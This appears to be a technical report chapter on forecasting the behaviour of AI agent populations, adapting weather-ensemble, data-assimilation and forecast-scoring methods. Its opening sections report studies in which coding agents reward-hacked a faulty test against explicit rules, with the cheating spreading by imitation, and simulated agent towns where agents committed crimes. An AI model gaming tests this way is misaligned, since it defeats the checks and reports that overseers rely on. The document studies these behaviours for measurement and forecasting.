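An early accident can also spread because it shows other agents a method or suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments whose designs and predictions were registered in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and required agents to report tasks they could not complete.

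One example was often enough to change an agent's behaviour. When a shared record of teammates' work contained no accepted cheat, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated. When it contained one, 86% did. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share rose from 44% to 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat.

With such a steep response, whether cheating spreads in a small team depends on chance. If each GPT-4.1 agent independently has a 9% chance of cheating first, at least one cheat appears in 31% of teams of four, 78% of teams of 16 and 99% of teams of 50. If the automatic check accepts that cheat, most of the other agents are likely to copy it. A forecaster can then be confident that cheating will spread in a large team, but can't tell in advance whether it will spread in a small one.

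Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents and planted one agent that always cheated in each network. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That last comparison does not prove contagion by itself, because most agents with a cheating neighbour were not assigned one at random. If some problems lead to more cheating than others, agents working on them will cheat more often, and so will their neighbours. The experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw provide stronger evidence. The network experiment also ended while cheating was still increasing, so it does not show the level at which cheating would have settled.

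The cheating did not last either. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents started a second problem in the same conversation but with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Early accidents therefore have lasting effects only if something carries them forward, such as a conversation, a shared record or the choices that other agents can see.

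### Early warning signs

Operators would like warning before a population reaches a tipping point. In many systems, the main sign is slower recovery from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. The population's fluctuations also grow, and each round's value becomes more similar to the last.

The formula with β and h shows how this would work. Suppose a population with β = 2 has settled on the opinion its agents favour less, and their bias toward the other opinion gradually increases. All agents update together once per round. The table gives the fraction of a small disturbance that remains after one round.

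| Bias, as a percentage of the value at which the population tips | Disturbance remaining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 88% |
| 100% | 100% |

The sign is real but comes late, since much of the change occurs in the last tenth of the way to the tipping point. It is also hard to measure, because estimating the remaining disturbance from 15 rounds of ordinary fluctuations gives a standard error of about 23 percentage points, more than the difference between 32% and 47%. Populations like those of Flint Ashery and colleagues can agree within those 15 rounds.

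Experimenters can instead change the opinions of 5% of the agents in a copy of the population, record how quickly the copy recovers, and repeat until the estimate is precise. They can also measure the agents' responses and calculate the tipping point directly, as the researchers did for stubborn agents. None of the agent experiments above tested whether slower recovery gives useful warning in practice.

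Even a precise measurement would miss some changes. If 35 stubborn agents arrive at once, the population has no time to show a gradual slowing of recovery before it tips. In a small group, chance may push the population across the boundary while it is still recovering quickly from most disturbances. False alarms are also possible, because fluctuations grow when many agents start reading the same news. If a population starts evenly divided between two equivalent options, signs of instability may not indicate which option will win.

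When cheating is contagious, the first accepted cheat may be the only warning, and there is little time to act on it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent posted in the team chat, naming the faulty test and repeating the rule. Among agents that read this message, 20% cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

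## How to build an ensemble of agent populations

If chance can lead a population to several different outcomes, a single simulated run shows only one of them. To estimate probabilities, a forecaster needs an ensemble, a set of runs that differ in whatever the forecaster is uncertain about. If 15 of 50 runs end with the agents agreeing on a false claim, the estimated probability of that outcome is 30%. Weather centres have made forecasts this way since 1992, and most of their techniques have an equivalent for AI agents.

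### One town, many histories

A simulated town built by the company Emergence AI shows why one run is not enough. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten agents, the same rules and more than 120 tools for talking, voting, trading and committing crimes. Four copies used a single model each and the fifth used a mixture. In 15 days the Claude agents committed no crimes and all survived. Fortune (2026) reported that the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and died out within four days. According to *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), the Gemini agents committed 683 crimes and survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and did not survive.

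Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each version several times and saw the same overall pattern, but they give figures for only one representative run of each. We therefore can't tell from the published numbers how much of the gap between 183 and 683 crimes came from the models and how much from chance. They also suggest that early data could predict what happens to a town, because the five towns had separated within a week. But each town had a different set of models, so knowing the models might have predicted the outcome just as well. A proper test needs many runs of the same town, only some of which collapse.

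Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) came closer to that in *Guardrails Between Agents*. The code for Emergence AI's town is not public, so they rebuilt the town from released material and ran it 95 times, including 16 pilot runs. Their version was smaller, with 39 tools and only Grok agents, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Because they were testing a rule-enforcement system they had designed themselves, they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

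In one of their studies, agents could report crimes. Under one set of rules, a valid report led to punishment only some of the time. Under the other, a signed record of every action proved each valid report. The table gives the number of crimes in each run.

| Rules | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports sometimes proven | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 | 53.4 |
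| Reports always proven | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 52.0 |

When only the seed changed, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123. Someone who ran each version once would have concluded that certain proof cuts crime by 97% if they used seed 4, or makes it six times worse if they used seed 0. The averages differ by 1.4 crimes with a standard error of about 25, so five runs of each version could reveal only a difference of at least about 50 crimes. Reducing the standard error to 10 would take about 31 runs of each.

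Sharing a seed did not make the two versions behave alike. Seed 0, for example, produced the fewest crimes under one set of rules and the most under the other. The seed fixed the town's random events but not the text Grok generated.

Much of the variation came from one agent, Anchor, which committed 90% of the crimes in this study. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". Averaging over ten agents does little to reduce the variation in a total that depends mostly on one of them. The number of crimes was the same in every run only when the software blocked all criminal actions, which made it zero. Even then, the number of attempts ranged from 3 to 75 in one set of three runs.

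Scores on tests of single agents vary much less. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which covers 60,000 task attempts, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Each score is an average over many separate tasks, whereas any event in a town can affect everything that happens later.

### Sampling the starting state

The forecasts in a weather ensemble start from slightly different estimates of today's atmosphere. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes an ensemble of 50 altered forecasts and one unaltered forecast, which the centre runs twice a day to predict the next 15 days. The starting state has about a billion numbers, so 50 sets of random changes would probably miss most of the combinations of changes that grow fastest. If the forecasts then stayed close together, forecasters couldn't tell whether the weather was predictable or the ensemble had missed those combinations.

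ECMWF therefore combines two methods. One repeats the centre's data assimilation, which estimates the present state from a recent forecast and new observations. ECMWF runs it 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations in proportion to their usual errors, so that the 50 estimates differ roughly as much as the measurements allow.

To build an ensemble, the forecaster draws many starting populations that all fit what they know. If a survey puts support for a proposal at 60%, give or take 5 points, the starting share of supporters should vary by that much between runs. The forecaster's guesses about what agents remember, what personas their owners gave them and who reads whom should also vary. For example, a network link that probably exists might appear in 70% of the runs.

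ECMWF's other method uses singular vectors, the small changes to the starting state that grow most over a fixed period, here 48 hours. Let x be a small change to the starting state and M a matrix that approximates what the weather model does to such changes. The leading singular vector is the x that makes ‖Mx‖/‖x‖ as large as possible.

Suppose agent A strongly influences agent B, but B does not influence A. In each round, any change in A's opinion halves, while the change in B's opinion becomes half its previous value plus twice the previous change in A's. A 1-point change in A therefore becomes 0.5 points in A and 2 points in B after one round, while a 1-point change in B becomes 0.5 points in B. The Lyapunov exponent is negative (ln 0.5), so all differences disappear in the long run, but a forecast for the next round is very sensitive to an error about A. The leading singular vector is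 therefore almost entirely a change in A.

The US weather service chose a cheaper method called breeding, which works as follows.

1. Add a small random change to the current estimate of the atmosphere.
2. Run one forecast from the changed state and one from the unchanged state, for perhaps six hours.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
4. Shrink this difference to the size of the original change.
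5. Add it to the newest estimate of the atmosphere and repeat.

After a few days, the fastest-growing patterns dominate the difference, which is called a bred vector. Toth and Kalnay (1995) describe bred vectors as estimates of the fastest sustained growth, and singular vectors as estimates of the fastest temporary growth. They consider bred vectors more likely to resemble the actual errors in a weather analysis. In the example with two agents, breeding would end with nearly all of the difference in B, because differences accumulate there. The singular vector instead shows where a difference would have the largest effect next.

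Breeding could be adapted to agents. An experimenter would copy a population, change the memories of five agents and run both versions for a few rounds. If 20 agents then differed, the experimenter would keep the differences in five of them, reset the other 15 to match the unchanged version, and continue. This is cruder than breeding in weather models, which shrinks all the differences between two runs by the same factor, because differences between conversations can't be scaled that way. Resetting agents can also leave inconsistent histories, in which one agent remembers a message that another never sent.

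Singular vectors are harder to apply to agent populations, because calculating them requires a smooth approximation of the model. An experimenter can instead change one agent at a time and see which change has the largest effect after a set number of rounds. For 1,000 agents with 20 repeats each, that takes 20,000 runs, so it makes sense to first use stand-ins that need less compute to find the changes most likely to have a large effect, then test those changes with the real agents.

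### Sampling the rules

Forecasts also go wrong because weather models describe clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes only approximately. Since November 2024, ECMWF has varied 27 uncertain elements of these descriptions at random within each forecast. The variations form patterns 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres across that last for 3 to 30 days, because an error in a model's treatment of clouds is likely to affect a whole region for some time.

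For agents, the uncertain factors include the wording of prompts, the temperature, the number of past messages an agent can read and the order in which agents act. These variations should also be shared between agents and last for a whole run. If one company runs 300 of the agents and the forecaster doesn't know its instructions, all 300 should get the same guess in any one run. If each agent got its own guess, the errors would average out and the ensemble's spread would be too narrow. The alternative wordings should be ones that owners might plausibly use, since even putting a persona into bullet points can change behaviour a great deal.

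Some weather ensembles combine several models in the hope that their faults differ. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues used 29 versions of one neural network, each trained from scratch. An agent ensemble can include different language models and successive versions of the same model. If the forecaster knows that 70% of the deployed agents run one model, 70% of the agents in each simulated population should run it too. Simulating populations that each use a single model would instead predict how uniform populations behave. Models from the same developer often share errors, so four of them may represent less uncertainty than four from different developers.

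### Copying, rewinding and rerunning

A simulated agent population consists of text, settings and model weights that a computer can store, so an experimenter can know its exact state, which meteorologists can never do for the atmosphere. The experimenter can therefore make a thousand exact copies of the population and change only the seeds. Any spread between those runs comes from chance within the population rather than ignorance of its starting state.

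Copies can also begin partway through a run. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulating societies, splits a running simulation at a chosen step, so that one branch continues unchanged while another receives an intervention. Splitting runs can also show when an outcome becomes fixed. Suppose the final share of supporters has a variance of 400 across full runs, but an average variance of 80 across 50 continuations of each of several populations saved at round 10. The first ten rounds then account for 80% of the variance.

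Being able to rerun a simulation also saves storage. Mahesh and colleagues produced about two petabytes of forecasts while keeping only 12 variables. They designed the ensemble so that anyone with the network's weights, the starting data and the random seed could regenerate a single forecast and record more detail. An agent researcher could likewise store brief summaries of 10,000 runs, then rerun the three in which cheating spread and record them in full.

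Exact reruns can easily fail, however. Mahesh and colleagues warn that software updates can change the random numbers and that hardware faults can alter results. They recommend using checksums, short codes computed from the output, to test whether a regenerated forecast matches the original. Commercial language models are harder to rerun exactly, since reusing a seed does not reproduce their responses. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not use the original Grok model because its developer had retired it.

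A partial solution is to record all of the model's responses. The experimenter can then replay a run exactly up to any moment without calling the model, and request new responses only after that. Each continuation will still differ.

### Dividing the variance

An ensemble with several sources of uncertainty can show which of them matters most. Suppose a forecaster tests 4 models, writes 5 equivalent prompts for each and runs every prompt with 10 seeds, for a total of 200 runs. The outcome is the percentage of agents that end up believing a claim, and the results vary as follows.

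- Among the 10 runs with the same model and prompt, the variance is 100 on average.
- Among the averages for the 5 prompts of one model, it is 35.
- Among the averages for the 4 models, it is 82.

The last two figures include leftover noise. Even if the wording had no effect, averages of 10 runs would vary by chance with a variance of 100/10 = 10, so the wording contributes 35 − 10 = 25. Likewise, averages over 5 prompts would have a variance of 35/5 = 7 even if the models were identical, so the choice of model contributes 82 − 7 = 75. The total variance is 100 + 25 + 75 = 200, of which seeds account for 50%, models for 37.5% and wordings for 12.5%.

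Learning which model the agents run would remove over a third of the variance in the forecast, and learning their exact prompts as well would remove another eighth. The remaining half comes from chance, and knowing more about the starting conditions would not reduce it.

The 200 runs are also much less informative than 200 independent ones. The variance of their overall average is

75/4 + 25/20 + 100/200 = 20.5

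About 10 independent runs with a variance of 200 would give the same precision. Increasing the number of seeds from 10 to 1,000 per prompt would lower the variance of the overall average only from 20.5 to 20.0, while raising the number of runs to 20,000. Using 8 models, with 5 prompts per model and 5 seeds per prompt, would lower it to 10.5 with the original 200 runs. Four models also give only a rough estimate of how much models differ. If their averages follow a bell curve, the true variance of those averages could plausibly be anything from a third of the measured 82 to 14 times as much.

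The design above is nested because each model has its own prompts. If every model gets the same five prompts, the design is crossed, and the forecaster can also check whether a wording that raises belief in one model lowers it in another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) crossed 3 models with 4 topics and 3 seeds, then ran all 36 combinations with agents working alone and on three kinds of network. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, opening opinions and speaking order, so the same three populations recurred throughout. The paper therefore warns that the 36 combinations are not independent and that its tests show only that the results are consistent within the grid, not that they hold more widely.

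The supply-chain games in *MANGO Arena* are a small real example. GPT-6 Luna agents played six games, two for each of three sequences of customer demand, with a fire at the supplier in every game. The same subtraction, applied to the published scores for how much each firm's orders fluctuated, splits the retailer's variance into about 86% from customer demand and 14% from rerunning the game. For the distributor, the factory and the supplier, all of the detectable variance comes from rerunning. Only the retailer deals directly with customers, while the other firms respond to orders from other agents, so the influence of customer demand seems to disappear after one step in the supply chain. Six games are far too few for these percentages to be reliable.

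The same study shows how a technical fault can be mistaken for variance between agents. When a call to a model failed, the program recorded an order of zero, as if the firm had chosen to buy nothing. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round of games. Deleting the affected runs would not be safe either, because failures may be more common in certain situations. The study's later version counts failed calls separately.

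### How many runs

If an outcome has probability p, the share of n independent runs that show it has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 runs and a true probability of 10%, the standard error of the estimate is about 4.2 percentage points, so an estimate of 6% or 14% would be unsurprising. Rare outcomes are a bigger problem because the ensemble may miss them entirely. The chance that a 1% event never occurs in 50 runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A forecaster who sees no such event in 50 runs can rule out only probabilities above about 6%, at 95% confidence. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1% event.

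Mahesh and colleagues studied rare heatwaves with an ensemble of 7,424 weather forecasts, made by running each of their 29 networks from 256 bred starting states. They ran the ensemble starting from each day of summer 2023. For one forecast in Louisiana, 10 of the 58 members (17%) of a smaller ensemble predicted extreme heat, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 28%. In the large ensemble, 18% of members did, with an interval from 17.1% to 18.9%.

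Ten days before a humid heatwave in Kansas City, no member of ECMWF's 50-member ensemble reached the combination of heat and humidity that later occurred, but some members of the 7,424-member ensemble did. Even a perfect small ensemble will miss some extremes. If real weather behaves like one more member of a perfect ensemble of 50, it has a 1 in 51 chance of being warmer than every member. With 7,424 members, the chance is 1 in 7,425.

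For ordinary weather, the extra members improved the main overall score by less than 5%. Adding members reduces only sampling error and cannot correct a fault that all members share. In 0.3% of the warm cases, the huge ensemble missed a temperature that ECMWF's much smaller one had covered. Forecasters also cannot know in advance which of the 7,424 members will be right.

Large ensembles of language-model agents are still expensive. One two-day run by Hyland-Wood and colleagues used up its $10 budget five simulated hours before the end, so 7,424 runs like it would cost more than $74,000. Fifty runs may be enough to forecast an average or a common outcome. To study rare disasters, an operator could run cheap stand-ins thousands of times to find dangerous conditions, then repeat those conditions with real agents. The accuracy of the stand-ins' estimate of how often a disaster happens would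 depend on how closely they imitate the agents.

Adding a few runs helps when the ensemble is tiny. Kong and colleagues found that estimates of how much separate conversations differed became steadily more precise as the number of runs rose from three to six, for all five models they tested.

The spread of outcomes across simulated runs also needs to be compared with a real spread. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compares 30 runs of a simulated technology forum, each covering 30 days, with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum Voat. Dividing a forum's single history this way provides many samples, but they are not true reruns because the forum's members and rules carry over from one period to the next.

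### Correcting the ensemble with observations

However good an ensemble is at the start, its members drift apart, and weather centres keep pulling them back toward reality through data assimilation. With a single quantity, the calculation is short. Let the forecast be x with error variance B, and let a new measurement be y with error variance R. The best combined estimate is

x + K(y − x), where K = B/(B + R)

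Suppose a simulation predicts that 40% of agents support a proposal, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and a survey of 100 real agents finds 52%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then B is 36, R is 25 and K is 0.59. The corrected estimate is 47%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which is lower than that of either source.

An ensemble Kalman filter applies this correction to every member and uses the spread of the ensemble to estimate B. It can also correct unmeasured quantities. For example, if simulated populations with more supporters also produce more posts, the filter can use a count of real posts to adjust its estimate of support.

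A particle filter changes how many copies of each member survive, but leaves the members themselves unchanged. Members close to the measurement get a high weight and are copied, while the others tend to disappear. With the survey result of 52%, a simulated population with 50% support gets about 16 times the weight of one with 40%.

The particle filter suits agents whose memories are text. To raise support from 40% to 47%, a Kalman filter has to rewrite some agents' memories, possibly in ways that contradict what other agents remember. A particle filter only copies whole populations, so their histories stay consistent. It also handles tipping points better. Suppose half of the simulated populations have settled near 2% support and half near 98%, and a rough measurement gives 90%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The Kalman correction moves a population at 2% to about 77%, where no population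 would have settled, while the particle filter discards that population.

It works poorly when the forecaster tries to match many agents individually. If each agent's choice is a coin toss as far as the forecaster knows, a simulated population has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten observed agents and about a 1 in a million chance of matching twenty. Researchers have tried both filters on agent-based models of pedestrian crowds, where the number of copies a particle filter needs also rises steeply with the number of people. A forecaster of AI agents would do better to match summary quantities, such as the share of supporters in each community.

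Supplying a simulation with current news is a related but simpler step. Zhang and colleagues draw on 21 sources of real-world data and give the simulated agents only what was available at the time, so that the data don't reveal the outcome when the simulation is tested on past events. This keeps the agents' surroundings up to date, while data assimilation also corrects the agents themselves when their simulated opinions differ from the measured ones.

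### What a forecaster would need to see

Emergence World records every action, message, memory and vote. Nobody has such a record for agents on the open internet, where each operator can inspect its own agents but sees only the public output of others. A useful minimum would be repeated samples of what agents believe or do, a map of which agents read which others, and the models, instructions and news sources that large groups of them share. Memories matter too, because two agents that now give the same answer may respond differently to the same message later if their memories differ.

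Random samples estimate averages well but often miss exceptional agents. A random survey of five of the ten agents in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town would have left out Anchor, and with it most of the crime, half the time. Operators would therefore need to look specifically for agents that behave unusually or whose output many others read.

Observations of text also contain errors that can be larger than the sampling error. When Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the mixed town for deception, it flagged 28 cases, and a check against the town's records confirmed 12. Seven were not deception, including true reports of thefts and arson, and the other nine could not be verified. A filter can allow for random errors by giving an observation less weight, but it cannot remove a consistent bias like this unless someone first checks a sample of the flags against reliable records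 and corrects the count.

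## How to score the forecasts and locate the horizon

If 14 of 20 runs in an ensemble reach outcome A, the forecast probability of A is 0.7. A single outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was right, because the forecast allowed for A either happening or not. Forecast verification therefore compares many forecasts with their outcomes.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

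(p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 when A happens and 0.49 when it does not. If A happens in 7 of 10 such cases, the average score is 0.7 · 0.09 + 0.3 · 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who always says 0.5, as if tossing a coin, scores 0.25. Skill expresses the improvement as a fraction of the baseline's score:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0. Here the skill is 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 0.16, even though the probability was exactly right. Nobody could do better without knowing which three cases would be the exceptions.

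A real ensemble would do slightly worse. If the true probability is 0.7, another 20 runs might give 12 or 16 instead of 14. On average, this sampling error raises the Brier score by about 0.01 and lowers the skill to 0.12.

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of p has an expected score of 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest at p = 0.7. Exaggerating to p = 1 would raise the expected score to 0.30. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a score strictly proper if only the forecaster's true probability gives the best expected result. The absolute difference between p and y fails this test, because the honest forecast would average 0.42 and a forecast of 1 would average 0.30.

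Another strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is risky for small ensembles. If none of 20 runs shows an event, the forecast probability is 0, and the penalty is infinite if the event occurs.

### Scoring a forecast of a share

For a quantity such as the share of agents that support a proposal, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the share is at most x, and let y be the share that occurs:

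CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. As Gneiting explains, the integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the share is at most 10%, at most 11% and so on. For an ensemble with runs x₁, x₂ and so on, an equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ · average |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first average is the distance between the runs and the outcome, and the second is the distance between pairs of runs. For a single run the second average is zero, so the CRPS equals the run's absolute error.

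This score suits populations with tipping points, such as the agents described earlier that choose between two equally good names and all end up with the same one. If half the runs in an ensemble end at 0% and half at 100%, the ensemble scores 50 − ½ · 50 = 25 points, whichever name wins. A single forecast of 50% scores 50 points, and a bet on one of the names also scores 50 on average. The ensemble gets credit for predicting that the agents will agree, even though it cannot predict which name they will choose.

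### Checking calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if events with a forecast probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To test this with a reliability diagram, the forecaster groups forecasts with similar probabilities, then plots how often the event happened in each group against the group's average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. If events forecast at 90% happen 70% of the time and events forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time, the forecasts are overconfident.

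Each group needs many cases. If the forecast event occurs in 7 of 10 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency is 35% to 93%. With 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%.

Calibrated forecasts can still be useless, because skill also requires telling cases apart. If A happens in half of all cases, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has no skill. A forecaster who can sort the cases into two equal groups, one where A has a probability of 0.7 and one where it has a probability of 0.3, has a skill of 0.16. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the skill is 0.64.

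A rank histogram tests the calibration of an ensemble that predicts a number. The forecaster sorts the runs from lowest to highest and notes where the outcome falls among them. With 19 runs there are 20 possible positions, including below the lowest run and above the highest. If the ensemble is calibrated, outcomes over many cases fall in each position about equally often. Too many outcomes at both ends mean the runs are too alike, too many in the middle mean they vary too much, and too many at one end indicate bias. According to a related check in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (2026), the range of K runs should contain the outcome in (K − 1)/(K + 1) of cases, which is 90% for 19 runs.

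Comparing spread with error is a quicker check. In a calibrated ensemble of n runs, the mean squared error of the ensemble average should be (1 + 1/n) times the variance between runs. If 20 runs typically have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the typical error should be about 6.1 points. A typical error of 12 points would mean that the ensemble's spread is far too small.

### Choosing a baseline

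The two standard baselines are persistence, which predicts no change, and the long-run frequency or average, which meteorologists call climatology. They can give opposite impressions of the same forecast. In an earlier example, support for a proposal settles near 41%, and 72% of any deviation from that level carries over to the next round. A forecaster who knows the agents' response function and the current share would have the following skill, measured by mean squared error.

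| Rounds ahead | Skill over persistence | Skill over the long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.001 |

Skill over persistence rises with lead time, so using only that baseline would never reveal a horizon. Skill over the long-run average is almost gone after five rounds, because little of today's deviation from that average remains. The forecast stays accurate to within a few points at any lead time, but after five rounds the long-run average is almost as accurate. A fair test uses whichever baseline is harder to beat at each lead time.

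The forecaster should also score the whole ensemble instead of one run. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* notes that the error of a single forecast eventually levels off well above that of the long-run average. Once the forecast state is unrelated to the actual one, the average squared difference between them is twice the variance, which is double the squared error of predicting the long-run average. A single run can therefore score worse than the long-run average while it still contains useful information.

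A long-run average is a meaningful baseline only once the population has settled. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that daily posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, rose rapidly to tens of thousands and then stayed within a fairly stable range. An average that included the early rise would predict later activity poorly, so it would be too easy for a forecast to beat.

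### A procedure for finding the horizon

Weather forecasters already have a method for locating the horizon. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) compared 107 ensemble forecasts from one year, each with 51 runs of 32 days, with a baseline ensemble built from 100 sequences of past weather at the same time of year. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the forecasts' continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was no longer significantly better than the baseline's, at the 99% level. For the weather at one place and moment, the horizon was 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and region.

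*The ecological forecast limit revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) turned this approach into a general procedure for ecology. A version for agent populations could work as follows.

1. Define the quantity, such as the share of agents that support a proposal at the end of a round.
2. Choose the score, the baseline and the smallest useful skill, for example 0.05.
3. Collect many cases, and forecast each one using only information available at its start.
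4. Calculate the skill separately for one round ahead, two rounds ahead and so on.
5. Find the lead time at which skill falls below the threshold.
6. Draw a new set of cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and find the horizon again. Do this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The threshold matters because skill may keep shrinking with lead time without reaching zero, as in the table above. A significance test would then detect skill at longer lead times as the number of cases grew, so the reported horizon would depend on the size of the study.

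The horizon can also depend on how much error is allowed. Wesselkamp and colleagues tested forecasts of tree height against the classes foresters use to grade a stand's productivity. When they allowed an error of one class, the average horizon for Douglas fir was zero years. Allowing two classes extended the horizon to the full 65 years of the simulation for three of the five species.

The starting time also makes a large difference to the horizon. In a toy model of an animal population, Wesselkamp and colleagues found a horizon of 9 generations from one starting time. The separate horizons from about 50 starting times averaged 16 generations, but averaging the skill across those times before locating the horizon gave 22. A study should therefore state how it combined its cases.

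A study should also publish the whole curve of skill against lead time, because skill sometimes disappears and returns. If skill is still above the threshold in the last round, the study has found only a minimum for the horizon. The result applies only to the forecasting method used, since a better one might predict further ahead.

### Messages and averages

The same procedure can give very different horizons for one population, depending on whether it scores forecasts of individual answers or of the overall share. In the example with 41% support, each agent looks at two others at random before answering. Even knowing the current share, a forecaster can say little more about a particular agent than that it has about a 41% chance of answering yes. The long-run frequency gives the same forecast, so skill for individual answers is close to zero even one round ahead. But the random choices of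 1,000 agents largely cancel out, and skill for the overall share stays above 0.05 for four rounds. If 95% of any deviation carried over to the next round instead of 72%, skill for the share would stay above 0.05 for 29 rounds, while individual answers would remain almost unpredictable.

Exact wording is even harder to predict. A forecaster who guesses each word correctly 80% of the time would get a whole 30-word message right about once in 800 attempts.

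*Certified World Models* (2026) measures several horizons in an artificial system with both chaotic and stable parts. A trained network could predict the chaotic part for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the permitted error, but it could predict a stable part, where differences between starting states shrink, for all 90 steps of the test. The designers built these properties into the system, so the result shows that the method can distinguish horizons, but not that agent populations have such distinct horizons. In real weather, Buizza and Leutbecher found considerably longer horizons for averages over large areas or many days than for single places and moments.

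Population averages are not always easier to predict than the behaviour of individual agents. When a population must settle on one of two equally good names, one agent's final choice is exactly as hard to forecast as the final share of agents using each name.

### Forecasts of agent populations so far

No published study from 2026 appears to score forecasts of a language-model population at each lead time and report where skill disappears. El and colleagues compared accuracy one round ahead with accuracy over whole runs. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) fits models that predict an agent's belief in the next round, then tests whether those models reproduce the population's behaviour.

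The closest work is *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026). In its main test, groups of 16 or 64 agents discussed 24 statements for six rounds, using either a Gemma or a Qwen model. Itkin forecast the average opinion in rounds 4 to 6 from either the opening opinions alone or the first three rounds. Each forecast used 1,000 simulated runs.

A simple baseline did surprisingly well using only two rates from the first three rounds: how often agents that had just agreed with the statement agreed again, and how often those that had disagreed switched to agreeing. For Qwen, the baseline's CRPS was equivalent to 2.9 percentage points in the share of agents that agreed, compared with 13 points for a model that also used the network of contacts and was fitted to the same three rounds. For Gemma, neither was reliably better.

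Itkin also found that good forecasts of individual agents do not guarantee good forecasts of the group. In the data from El and colleagues, knowing the opinions of an agent's contacts improved predictions of its next answer in all 16 settings. Yet in one setting, a model that used those opinions missed the group's share by an average of 27 points over a run, compared with 9 for a model that left out other agents. Itkin chose this setting to illustrate the problem, so it is not typical. Such reversals probably happen because a simulation builds on its own earlier predictions, so small errors can push it toward situations that the real agents never reach.

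These scores cannot locate a horizon because they combine several rounds. Rounds 4 to 6 share one score, and another of Itkin's experiments reports average errors through rounds 3, 6 and 12. An average through round 12 includes the easier early rounds, so it could still show skill even if the forecasts had stopped being useful many rounds earlier. Existing methods could score each round separately, given enough cases for a reliable result in every round.

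### Potential and real skill

A forecaster without real outcomes can still test how well a simulation's runs can be predicted from one another. The forecaster sets one run aside, treats it as the real population, forecasts it from the other runs, and repeats this for every run. The result is called potential predictability. Measuring real skill requires forecasting a deployed population.

Potential predictability can greatly overstate how well a simulation predicts the real population. If all the simulated runs end with between 58% and 62% support, each run predicts the others well. The real population may still end at 45%, perhaps because the simulation left out an influential agent. Every run contains the same mistake, so comparing runs cannot reveal it.

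Wesselkamp and colleagues treat potential predictability as an upper limit on a model's real skill, but climate forecasters have found apparent exceptions. *The Signal-to-Noise Paradox in Climate Forecasts* (Weisheimer, Baker and colleagues, 2024) discusses ensembles whose average predicts the real climate better than it predicts the ensemble's own members.

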